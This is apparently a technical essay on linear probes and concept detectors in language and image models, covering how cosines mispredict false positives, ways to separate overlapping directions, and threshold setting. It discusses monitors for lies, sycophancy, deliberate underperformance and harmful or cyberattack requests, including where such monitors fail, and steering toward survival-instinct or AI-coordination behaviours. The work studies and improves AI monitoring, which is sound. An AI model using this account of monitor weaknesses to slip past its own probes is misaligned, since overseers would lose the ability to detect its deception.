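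Two detectors can also have a high cosine without responding to each other's concepts. Suppose the features for concepts A and B lie along the first and second axes, and their detectors are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both scaled to length 1. The detectors' cosine is 0.5 only because they share the third axis, and both will respond to whatever lies along it.

The cosine between the detectors for concepts A and B is the right one to use in the common case where both detectors are differences in means that subtract the same neutral texts. B's detector then points exactly from the neutral mean to the mean of B's examples, which is the average change in the input to A's detector when neutral texts are replaced with B's examples. Predicting false positives still requires multiplying the cosine by the length of that change and comparing the result with the noise.

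The substitution fails badly with logistic regression. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the weights of 150 probes, covering 25 tasks in two language models, with their activation patterns, the directions in which activations change on average as each probe's score rises. The patterns were almost identical to the differences in means, with a median cosine of 0.99. But the probes' weights had a median cosine with the patterns of only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The tilt that keeps unrelated variation out of a probe's score is therefore large here.

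The difference between classifier weights and activation patterns may not show up with few training examples. In *Probing the Probes*, which covers 148 visual concepts, the two were nearly the same with 10 examples and clearly different with 50.

A formula that works for any linear detector uses the examples of B directly:

shift = u_A · (mean activation with B − mean activation on neutral text) / standard deviation of the score

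With a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the neutral average, the detector fires on B's examples whenever the noise exceeds 2.33 minus the shift. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a closely related result about a probe that learns to tell squares from circles among red shapes and is then applied to blue ones. The probe separates the average blue square from the average blue circle by the distance between them times the cosine between the shape directions for red and blue shapes. If the cosine is zero, the probe can't separate the averages, and if it is negative, the probe puts them in the wrong order.

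The formula describes averages, so it can still mispredict false positives. A neighbouring concept may make the scores more variable without changing their mean, which also pushes some of them over the threshold. Features may not combine additively, as with the perpendicular axes for pleasantness and intensity. The safest approach is to run the detector on real examples of the neighbouring concept and count the false positives.

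### Two definitions of entanglement

Researchers define entanglement in ways that reflect this difference between comparing directions and measuring responses. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, call two concepts entangled if their directions point in similar ways. They learned directions for 40 attributes of celebrity photographs and found high cosines between attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones. To summarise how separate a concept is from all the others, they use an orthogonality score:

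orthogonality = 1 − average of |cosine with each other concept|

A score of 1 means the direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 0 means it lies along the same line as each of them.

This definition has the advantage of needing only the directions. It also fits the paper's starting point better than it would fit a set of probes, because the paper's formula for a single attribute works out to the difference in means. But the average can rank concepts in the wrong order by their risk of false positives. Suppose one of 40 concepts has a direction that is perpendicular to 38 others and has a cosine of 0.6 with the last. Its orthogonality is 1 − 0.6/39, or 0.985, although in the illustrative model its detector fires on 75% of that neighbour's examples. A concept with a cosine of 0.05 with all 39 others has a lower orthogonality, 0.95, but its detector fires on only about 2% of any neighbour's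 examples. The score also treats a cosine of −0.6 the same as 0.6, though a negative cosine causes no false alarms on texts that contain only the neighbour.

Erogullari and colleagues then train the directions to be perpendicular, and the results are almost perpendicular. But as the last two rows of the table of detectors show, once directions have been adjusted to have a cosine of zero, the cosine no longer indicates how much each one responds to the other's concept.

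Nicolson and colleagues call the direction for concept A entangled with concept B if every example of B scores higher along it than every example without B. This definition uses the right quantity, which is how B's examples score along A's direction. It also allows A's direction to be entangled with B without B's direction being entangled with A. In their experiments, however, they looked for entanglement using tables of cosines.

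Taken literally, Nicolson and colleagues' definition of entanglement is also too strict to be of much use, because it requires A's direction to separate examples of B from the rest with an AUROC of exactly 1. In the illustrative model, a neighbour at a cosine of 0.6 would have an AUROC of 0.98 against neutral text and set off the detector 75% of the time, but it wouldn't count as entangled. Nicolson and colleagues apply the same condition to a direction's own concept, and they mention in a footnote that real classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy, so many directions would fail that test as well. The definition can also be too loose. It doesn't refer to a threshold, so it would count a neighbour whose examples all score slightly above the rest, even if none of them came close to setting off the detector.

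A more practical definition for detector builders would call A's detector entangled with B if, among texts that don't contain A, it fires clearly more often on texts with B than on similar texts without B at the threshold in use.

### The cross-response table

A cross-response table gives the results of this test for every pair of concepts. Each row is a detector, each column is a set of examples, and each entry is the share of those examples on which the detector fires. The table below is an illustrative example for three detectors that point exactly along their concepts' features. The noise and threshold are the same as before, but lying now has a strength of 5, flattery 3 and cruelty 8. The cosine is 0.4 between lying and flattery, 0.2 between lying and cruelty, and −0.3 between flattery and cruelty.

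| Detector | Neutral texts | Lying only | Flattery only | Cruelty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1% | 99.6% | 13% | 23% |
| Flattery | 1% | 37% | 75% | 0% |
| Cruelty | 1% | 9% | 0.1% | 100% |

The diagonal entries are true positive rates, and the rest are false positive rates. Unlike a table of cosines, this table isn't symmetric. The flattery detector fires on 37% of lies, but the lying detector fires on 13% of flattery, because lying is the stronger feature. The lying detector also fires more often on cruelty than on flattery, although its cosine with cruelty is half its cosine with flattery. So even when the detectors match the features perfectly, the neighbour with the highest cosine may not be the main source of false positives.

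The flattery column should exclude texts that also contain lies, because correct detections of those lies would be counted as false positives. Each column also needs enough examples to measure low rates, since a detector that fires on none of 250 texts could still fire on up to about 1.5% of such texts in general. The examples should include the cases most likely to cause false positives, such as flattery that comes close to lying but doesn't.

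*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tests linear probes for several concepts in two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The concepts include whether a text is about science and whether its sentiment is positive. Each probe is tested on its own concept and on the others. Each yes-or-no probe was almost perfectly accurate on its own concept and at chance on all the others, which suggests very little entanglement between the concepts.

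That table reports accuracy, though, and a detector can score at chance whether it fires rarely or often. On a task where half the texts are positive in sentiment and half are negative, a science detector would be 50% accurate if it fired on 1% of the positive texts and 1% of the negative texts, or on 99% of each. The result shows that the science probe can't tell positive texts from negative ones, but it doesn't show how often the probe fires on texts that aren't about science.

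### Do cosines predict the response in real models?

Few studies compare the cosines between detectors with how often those detectors fire on each other's concepts at a fixed threshold. The closest evidence comes from two studies of how well a probe trained on one data set works on another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained logistic regression probes in Llama-3.3-70B on several kinds of truth and falsehood. Five of the data sets contain ordinary true and false statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Others cover sycophantic lies, insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-played deception. They tested every probe on every data set, which gives a cross-response table measured in AUROC.

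Probes for any of the five ordinary kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they were close to chance at detecting sycophantic lies. In another data set, the model is told to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. A probe trained on that data set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, so if it were used as a lie detector there, it would flag true statements more readily than false ones.

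The ordinary cosine between two probes was a mediocre guide to these results, accounting for 56% of the variance in AUROC. A modified version, the Mahalanobis cosine, accounted for 98%:

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

Here u and v are the two probes' weight vectors and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. The expression is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It compares probe weights, so it contains Σ rather than the Σ⁻¹ that whitens differences in means.

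The two versions differ so much because the activations vary mainly along a few axes. Their effective dimension was below 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights along the thousands of axes where the activations barely vary hardly affect its scores, but those weights count fully toward the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, repeated the comparison with more models, layers and subjects. They report that the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for more than 93% of the variance in every condition. The ordinary cosine was much less consistent:

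| Probes compared | Variance in AUROC explained by the ordinary cosine |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-70B | 44% |
| Truthfulness, Llama-8B | 53% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen-7B | 66% |
| Gender classification, Llama-70B | 72% |
| General language tasks, Llama-70B | 6% |

The last row, which covers the general language tasks, is probably the most relevant to false positives. These tasks differ from one another more, as separate concepts do, while the probes within the truthfulness and gender groups all detect versions of the same thing. The ordinary cosine was almost useless for the general language tasks.

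Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte also derive why the Mahalanobis cosine tracks AUROC. If a probe's scores have a bell-shaped distribution within each of two equally common classes, its AUROC depends only on the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes. This ratio is the shift from the additive model, and the Mahalanobis cosine depends on it too. When the classes are far enough apart, AUROC and the Mahalanobis cosine change with the ratio in such similar ways that plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relationship is weaker for difference-in-means directions, where the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for only 79% of the variance.

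These studies measure AUROC, not false positive rates, but we can convert between them using the illustrative model. If a detector separates a neighbour's examples from neutral text with an AUROC of 0.55, it fires on about 1.6% of those examples. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to 9%, 0.92 to 37%, and 0.98 to 75%. The conversion depends on the threshold and assumes bell-shaped scores, which real detectors may not produce.

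The Mahalanobis cosine also has a practical limit: computing it requires labelled examples of the second concept, in order to train a probe on them and estimate their covariance. Anyone who has those examples can measure false positives directly by running the first detector on them and counting how often it fires. The ordinary cosine needs no new examples, but it predicts false positives poorly.

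Cosine similarity better predicts how well a probe transfers in some easier cases. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compares probes for a single quantity, a model's preferences, at different layers. Among later layers, where the probes' directions had cosines of at least 0.5 with each other, a probe from one layer also predicted preferences well at another. Between early and late layers, the cosines were low and the probes predicted poorly.

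### A harm detector and its closest neighbours

Inputs that resemble the target in every respect except the one that matters are the most likely to cause false alarms. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested detectors for harmful requests on such inputs in five language models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each detector was a difference in means between 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Schwarz set the threshold so that about 95% of a separate set of harmful requests would exceed it.

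The detectors were then tested on additional harmful requests from AdvBench and on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. The AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999, and the detectors blocked at most 3 of the 250 harmless prompts.

For the harder test, Schwarz used 70 matched pairs. Both requests in a pair have the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asks for something harmful and the other for legitimate work. For example, someone may want to spread a malicious program, or to analyse it as part of an authorised response to an attack. The directions and thresholds stayed the same:

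| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Harmless partners blocked, of 70 | XSTest prompts blocked, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

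The Llama detector blocked none of the XSTest prompts, but it blocked all the legitimate requests except one. Results were similar on three further sets with 380 pairs in total, where the detectors blocked between 47% and 100% of the harmless partners.

AdvBench and Alpaca differ in topic as well as harmfulness, so a difference in means between them contains both. Under the additive model, a legitimate request about malicious software gets the topic's full contribution to its score, which is usually enough on its own to reach the threshold. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, an AUROC of 0.998 puts the two groups in the broad test about 4 standard deviations apart, while the AUROCs on the matched pairs correspond to only 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations. Most of the separation in the broad test therefore probably came from differences that disappear when the topic is the same.

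The model also explains why, in Schwarz's results, the harmful request outscored its harmless partner in 83–93% of pairs, which is better than the AUROCs would suggest. The topic adds about the same amount to both scores in a pair, so its effect cancels when they are compared. That amount differs between topics, so a harmless request on one topic can outscore a harmful request on another. A detector in use scores one request at a time and can't benefit from the cancellation.

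Moving the threshold helps only somewhat. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates was still 23–33%, where random guessing would give 50%. More flexible classifiers trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the harmless partners but caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests.

Simple classifiers based on the frequency of words or strings of letters reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test without using a language model's activations. On the matched pairs, they fell almost to chance, at 0.535 and 0.567. A near-perfect score on the broad test is therefore no evidence that a detector can recognise harmful requests rather than just dangerous subjects.

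How much these false positives matter depends on who uses the system. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful and that 2% of the others, or 198, are legitimate work on the same topics. If the Llama detector matched the rates in the table and flagged none of the remaining requests, it would catch all 100 harmful requests and block about 195 legitimate ones, for a precision of 34%. At a computer security firm, where much of the legitimate work concerns dangerous topics, the detector would block most of the staff's requests.

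The matched pairs also have weaknesses. Language models wrote the candidates, and Schwarz decided which requests counted as harmful, although an automated judge agreed with him on 94% of them. Two of the five models were versions that their publishers had modified to change their tendency to refuse. By the criteria Schwarz set in advance, the failure was clear in three models, and the results were mixed in the other two, the smaller and larger Qwen models.

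The activations contained enough information to tell the partners apart. Schwarz trained new classifiers on matched pairs in three models, and these reached AUROCs of 0.980–0.995 on held-out pairs, so the failure came from the directions learned from the broad data. But a word-frequency classifier trained on the same pairs also reached 0.955. The partners must therefore differ partly in their wording, and it isn't possible to tell from these pairs how much the new classifiers rely on anything beyond that.

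## Can overlapping directions be separated?

A detector may produce false positives on a neighbouring concept because its direction was poorly chosen, as Schwarz's retrained classifiers suggest. A better direction can remove them, but it usually also reduces the number of true positives.

For example, concepts A and B might have features a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine is 0.6. As in the illustrative model, each concept has a strength of 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A detector that points along a, with a threshold of 2.33, fires on 1% of neutral texts but on 75% of texts that contain only B. The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold. Texts with only B score 3 on average, so the threshold must be 5.33 for the detector to fire on only 1% of them. But texts with A score 5 on average, so the detector then catches just 37% of them.

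### Projecting the neighbour out

Changing the direction works much better. Subtracting the part of a that lies along b gives

w = a − (a · b) b

which is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), or (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. This direction is perpendicular to b, so B no longer affects the score and the threshold can return to 2.33. Texts with A now score 4 instead of 5, and the detector catches 95% of them.

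In general, projecting out a neighbour at cosine c leaves √(1 − c²) of the target's signal. This table gives the true positive rate on texts that contain only A, when neutral texts and texts with only B each set off the detector at most 1% of the time:

| Cosine between a and b | Higher threshold | Neighbour projected out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 99% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 95% |
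| 0.8 | 9% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 44% |

No linear detector does better than projection under these conditions. At a cosine of 0.9, though, the two concept directions overlap so much that even projection misses more than half of the target texts.

### Several neighbours at once

Projecting out several neighbours one after another fails if they overlap, because subtracting the second can bring back some of the first. The remedy is to invert the table of dot products. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions of all the listed concepts. The table of their dot products, called the Gram matrix, is G = VᵀV, and the columns of

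W = V G⁻¹

are the new detectors. Since WᵀV is the identity matrix, each detector has a dot product of 1 with its own concept and 0 with every other concept on the list. After scaling to length 1, the detector for concept i keeps 1/√(G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ of its signal. With only two concepts, this is the same as projecting one neighbour out.

In the earlier example of lying, flattery and cruelty, the flattery detector fired on 37% of lies, and the lying detector fired on 23% of cruel texts. Inverting the table of cosines (0.4, 0.2 and −0.3) lowers every such false positive rate to 1%, but it also reduces detection. The lying detector catches 97% of lies, down from 99.6%, and the flattery detector catches only 56% of flattery, down from 75%. Flattery was the weakest feature, so its detector was the most sensitive to losing signal.

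Removing many neighbours can remove most of the target direction. Suppose ten neighbours are perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of only 0.3 with the target. Together they make up 10 × 0.3² = 90% of the target direction's squared length. With all ten removed, the detector catches 23% of the target texts.

Some researchers instead use the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which keeps the first direction, makes the second perpendicular to it, makes the third perpendicular to both, and so on. The result depends on the order of the directions, and the first detector responds to the other concepts exactly as before. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) applied the procedure to directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. The largest cosine afterwards was 0.069, which the paper takes as confirmation that the model itself represents these concepts at nearly right angles.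 But Gram–Schmidt produces right angles from any set of directions in which none is a linear combination of the others, so the small cosines don't support that conclusion. They also don't show that the detectors have fewer false positives.

### Weighting by the inverse covariance

Both methods so far need a list of neighbours. Linear discriminant analysis, which produces the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), can reduce the response to a neighbour that nobody has named, provided the neighbour varies within the training texts. Suppose B appears in a share p of them, equally often with and without A. Its presence adds a variance of k = 25p(1 − p) along b, and the Fisher direction is then proportional to

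a − k/(1 + k) × (a · b) b

This is a partial projection, which removes more of b the more B varies in the training texts:

| Training texts that contain B | Detector fires on texts with only B | Detector catches texts with only A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 5% | 24% | 99% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 97% |

A neighbour that is rare in training but common in use is therefore a problem for this method.

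### Neighbour examples as negatives

A more direct approach is to put texts with the neighbour among the examples without the target. For a difference in means, the proportion matters. If a share q of the negative examples contain only B and the rest are neutral, the learned direction is proportional to

a − q b

and its dot product with b is 0.6 − q. At q = 0.6, this is exactly the projected direction. A larger share overcorrects. If all the negatives contain B, the direction is a − b, which separates A from B very well but separates A from neutral text badly. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on neutral text, the detector catches only 46% of texts with A.

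A classifier depends less on the mix of negatives. Given the averages of the three groups, a linear classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest average has the direction a − 0.6b for any mix. Real classifiers also have to handle noise, so the mix still affects them somewhat.

Some studies already train probes this way. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which looks for traces of concepts that a model is supposed to suppress, includes prompts that are close in meaning to the target concept but don't contain it ("hard negatives"). Schwarz's retraining on matched pairs is still the best evidence that such examples improve detection, though part of the improvement may come from wording specific to those pairs.

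### Balancing the training examples

The balanced comparison that tests whether an overlap comes from co-occurrence in the examples also removes that overlap:

v_A = ½(μ_AB − μ_B) + ½(μ_A − μ₀)

Here μ_AB is the mean activation for texts with both concepts, μ_A and μ_B are the means for texts with only A and only B, and μ₀ is the mean for texts with neither.

In the earlier set of 200 texts, 75 contained both concepts, 75 contained neither, 25 contained only A, and 25 contained only B. If the network's own features are perpendicular, the unbalanced detector for A fires on 46% of texts with only B, and the balanced one fires on 1%. Balancing raises the variance of the estimate by a third, because the two groups of 25 now count as much as the two groups of 75.

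Balancing corrects only the overlap that comes from the examples. If the features themselves have a cosine of 0.6, balancing recovers direction a exactly, and the false positive rate on texts with only B falls from 96% to 75%. Reducing the rate further requires one of the other methods.

### Patterns and filters

The projected direction (0.8, −0.6) detects A well but describes it poorly, because the activation moves along (1, 0) when A appears in a text. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) named these two kinds of vector in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, while working on brain recordings. A pattern describes how the measurements change when the signal of interest changes. A filter is a set of weights for reading the signal from the measurements.

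In one of their examples, the first of two sensors records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal, so the filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal never reaches the second sensor. The filter's weights are the right ones for a brain-computer interface, which needs to recover the signal, but a surgeon who used them to locate the signal might cut in the wrong place.

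In a second example, two groups differ only in their average reading on the first sensor. The best filter still gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two sensors is correlated and the second reading helps cancel it. The filter's output correlates at 0.92 with the group labels, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone.

For a single filter w, the corresponding pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the measurements. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction between filters and patterns to concept directions in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. With balanced examples, the difference in means is a pattern, and a linear probe fitted by least squares is a filter. They extend the distinction to sparse autoencoders, where the weights that compute a dictionary entry's activity act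 as a filter and the vector the entry adds back to the activation acts as a pattern. They recommend using the filter to detect a concept and the pattern to specify which concept a model should not rely on.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared patterns with filters (the weights of a linear classifier) in image networks where they could measure the true direction. They used skin photographs with an added timestamp, hand X-rays with raised brightness, and synthetic birds with interchangeable parts. For each image, they measured how the network's activations changed when the concept was present. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, and on all three data sets, patterns had a higher cosine with this change than filters did. Filters were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. They recommend patterns for most uses, but accept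 that filters may be better for deciding whether a concept is present.

The distinction also matters for projection, because the vector to remove is the neighbour's pattern rather than its probe's weights. In the example, a probe for B that doesn't respond to A has the weights (0, 1). These are perpendicular to the original detector for A, (1, 0), so projecting them out changes nothing, and the detector still fires on 75% of texts with only B. Someone with only B's probe could multiply its weights by Σ to recover the pattern before projecting it out.

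### When the gain disappears

The 95% figure assumes that the detector's builder knows b exactly. Suppose instead that the estimate of b contains random error and has a reliability of r, meaning that two independent estimates have a cosine of r. Projecting out the estimate leaves a cosine between the new detector and the true b of

c(1 − r) / √(1 − rc²)

| Reliability of the neighbour's direction | Texts with only B that set off the detector | True positive rate if a higher threshold brings that down to 1% |
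|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 0.92 | 2% | 93% |
| 0.45 | 30% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 50% |
| 0 | 75% | 37% |

Reliabilities of 0.92 and 0.45 roughly correspond to 128 and 8 stories per side in the experiment by Scherbakov and colleagues. So with only a few examples of the neighbour, projection may leave much of the problem unsolved. At a reliability of zero, projection is no better than raising the threshold.

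The gain from projection can also disappear when the neighbour B is evidence for the target A. Texts that contain both score 8 on average on the original detector, so it still catches 99.6% of them with the threshold raised to 5.33, compared with 95% for the projected detector. If more than about 93% of the texts with A also contain B, the original detector with the higher threshold finds more of the texts with A.

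Even when two concepts occur separately, projecting one out of the other may remove something central to both. Suppose lying and flattery overlap because the network uses the same representation of insincerity for both, and each also has a component of its own. A new kind of lie might contain the insincerity at full strength but lack the component specific to lying, which could reflect the style of the training examples. With a cosine of 0.6 between lying and flattery, the original detector would catch 75% of these lies. Projecting flattery out would reduce that to 20%.

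### Training directions to be perpendicular

Erogullari and colleagues adjust all the concept directions together, instead of correcting one detector at a time. Their loss function is

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_CAV measures how badly the directions describe the activations, the rows of C are the directions, and CCᵀ is their table of cosines. The second term adds up the squared differences between that table and the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weight α sets how strongly the loss favours right angles.

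Erogullari and colleagues started from differences in means in two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and a set of synthetic birds in which each type of beak came with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the cosines were close to zero in every case. The average AUROC usually rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting value. On CelebA with VGG16, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. The researchers also varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ in a separate test. Values between 0.0001 and 1 gave both right angles and a good AUROC, while much larger values made the AUROC drop steeply.

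Neither result measures how often the detector for one attribute fires on another. AUROC on the whole collection depends partly on neighbouring attributes, because the negatives for "necktie" include photographs with a moustache but no necktie. But AUROC averages over all the negatives, so it can change little even when results on those photographs change a lot.

Whether overlapping directions should be made perpendicular depends on why they overlap. The next table compares two cases. In the first, the network's own features have a cosine of 0.6, and the learned directions match them. In the second, the features are perpendicular, but the concepts co-occur in the examples, which tilts the learned directions to (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). "Nearest perpendicular pair" means the two perpendicular directions closest to the originals, which is roughly what the loss is designed to produce.

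| Source of the overlap | A's detector | Fires on only B | Catches only A | Catches A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's features | Unchanged | 75% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Network's features | Nearest perpendicular pair | 23% | 99% | 100% |
| Network's features | B's direction projected out | 1% | 95% | 95% |
| Co-occurrence in examples | Unchanged | 46% | 98% | 100% |
| Co-occurrence in examples | Nearest perpendicular pair | 1% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
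| Co-occurrence in examples | B's direction projected out | 0% | 98% | 46% |

If co-occurrence caused the overlap, making the directions perpendicular recovers the true features, while projecting out the learned direction for B overcorrects because that direction contains some of A. If the features themselves overlap, making the directions perpendicular separates them only partly. Both causes are probably present in CelebA, since neckties and moustaches occur together in photographs of men, and the networks also saw such photographs in training.

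Erogullari and colleagues show a practical benefit beyond the cosines. They added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and to 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use it as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the timestamp's original direction from the activations made the network less accurate on clean photographs, because the direction overlapped with others. Removing the adjusted direction kept accuracy high on both clean and timestamped photographs. This is evidence that adjusting a direction reduces the side effects of removing it, which is related to reducing false positives but isn't the same thing.

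### Removing only part of the overlap

Complete separation may not be desirable when a concept has a lot in common with its neighbours. In *RepIt*, Siu, Henry and colleagues (2025) compared directions for single categories of harmful requests with directions for 21 other harmful categories. The target direction often lay largely within the space spanned by the others, so they removed only a fraction of the common part. They then tested whether using the resulting direction to intervene on a model affected only the chosen category, and found it much more specific than the original difference in means. Because this tests behaviour, it is stronger evidence of separation than small cosines, but it doesn't measure a detector's false positive rate.

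In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) remove irrelevant variation rather than specific neighbouring concepts. They pass the activations through a sparse autoencoder and find the k dictionary entries whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept. They then set the other entries to zero, rebuild the activations, and compute the concept direction from the rebuilt activations.

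For Llama-3.1-8B, they tried four values of k between 1,000 and 10,000, out of 131,072 entries. They measured how far steering raised the share of answers that showed the desired behaviour, using 50 prompts per concept. These are the results for differences in means:

| Concept | Original direction | Denoised, average of four settings | Denoised, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 38% | 40.5% | 46% |
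| Refusal | 34% | 29% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 22.5% | 26% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 14% | 13.5% | 18% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise the best settings, but choosing the best of four noisy results exaggerates the gain. A single prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points. Averaged over all settings and concepts, denoising raised the success rate from 19.7% to 21.8%. For linear probes, it lowered the rate from 17.3% to 14.1%.

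The experiment did not measure cosines or false positives, and there is little reason to expect this method to separate concepts with similar directions. If flattery is more common in the examples with lies, dictionary entries for flattery will also differ between the two groups, and the procedure will keep them.

*Probing the Probes* tries to reduce false positives by learning a second direction from the images that wrongly set off a detector, then projecting that direction out of the original one. This method doesn't require guessing the neighbouring concepts in advance, but if some of the supposed false positives are unlabelled examples of the target, the projection would remove part of the target too. For most concepts, including palm trees, televisions and windowpanes, the corrected directions gave clearer pictures when the researchers generated images to maximise the score, which suggests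 the directions are purer. To measure the improvement directly, one could count how many new images of sky still set off the corrected "building" detector at a threshold that catches as many buildings as before.

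## How should a detector's threshold be set within one model?

A detector needs a threshold even when its direction separates the concept well from its neighbours. The usual method is to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, then find the threshold that produces that many. The calculation is simple, but the result depends heavily on the texts used to count false alarms and on how each text's token scores are combined.

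### The quantile rule

1. Collect texts without the concept that played no part in learning the direction or choosing the layer.
2. Choose a tolerable false positive rate, such as 1%.
3. Score each text exactly as the detector will score texts in use, with the same layer, the same tokens and the same way of combining them.
4. Sort the scores and put the threshold where the chosen share of them lies above it. With 1,000 texts and a rate of 1%, that is between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.
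5. Score held-out texts that do contain the concept. The share above the threshold is the true positive rate.

The threshold is a quantile of the scores, here the 99th percentile. This rule requires no assumption about the shape of their distribution, but it relies on the very few texts with the highest scores. If ten of 1,000 texts score above the threshold, the true false positive rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

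| Texts without the concept | Chosen rate | Texts above the threshold | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 0.03–5.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.5–1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8–1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.003–0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05–0.18% |

The relative error depends on the number of texts above the threshold, so estimating a rate ten times lower with the same precision takes ten times as many texts. The intervals also assume that the texts are independent. A hundred replies from one conversation provide less information than a hundred from different conversations.

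### The choice of negatives

The illustrative detector from earlier sections shows how much the texts without the concept (the negatives) matter. Its scores have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 on neutral text, 5 on the target concept and 2 on a neighbour at a cosine of 0.4. Each row below has a false positive rate of 1% on its own set of negatives:

| Negatives | Threshold | Fires on neutral text | Fires on the neighbour | Catches the target |
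|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text only | 2.33 | 1% | 37% | 99.6% |
| 95% neutral, 5% neighbour | 2.95 | 0.16% | 17% | 98% |
| Neighbour only | 4.33 | under 0.001% | 1% | 75% |

A single false positive rate therefore means little without a description of the negatives. The mixed set is the most misleading, because its overall rate is 1% but its rate on the neighbour is 17%. Reporting one rate for neutral text and one for each neighbour concept is better, because the builder can then set a different limit for each. For example, a limit of 10% on the neighbour gives a threshold of 3.28, at which the detector still catches 96% of the target texts.

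Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report their results in this way. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured false positives separately on four kinds of harmless input:

- short, ordinary coding requests
- short security questions that look like attacks, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked
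- longer conversations about security that never turn malicious
- ordinary coding requests with whole code repositories attached, averaging more than 900,000 tokens

These are the rates for four of their probes, which differ mainly in how they combine the scores of a text's tokens:

| Probe | Ordinary requests | Security questions | Security conversations | Very long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
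| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax, sum of the highest scores on 20 learned directions | 1.12% | 6.0% | 9.8% | 82.1% |
| Rolling attention, highest weighted average of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 1.2% |

On ordinary requests, the four probes look almost the same. On the other inputs, their rates range from 0.5% to 82%.

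Kramár and colleagues didn't fix a false positive rate in advance. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of errors, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security topics. But the data they used to choose thresholds contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so the rule reduces to minimising

50 × (false positive rate on ordinary traffic) + 5 × (share of attacks missed)

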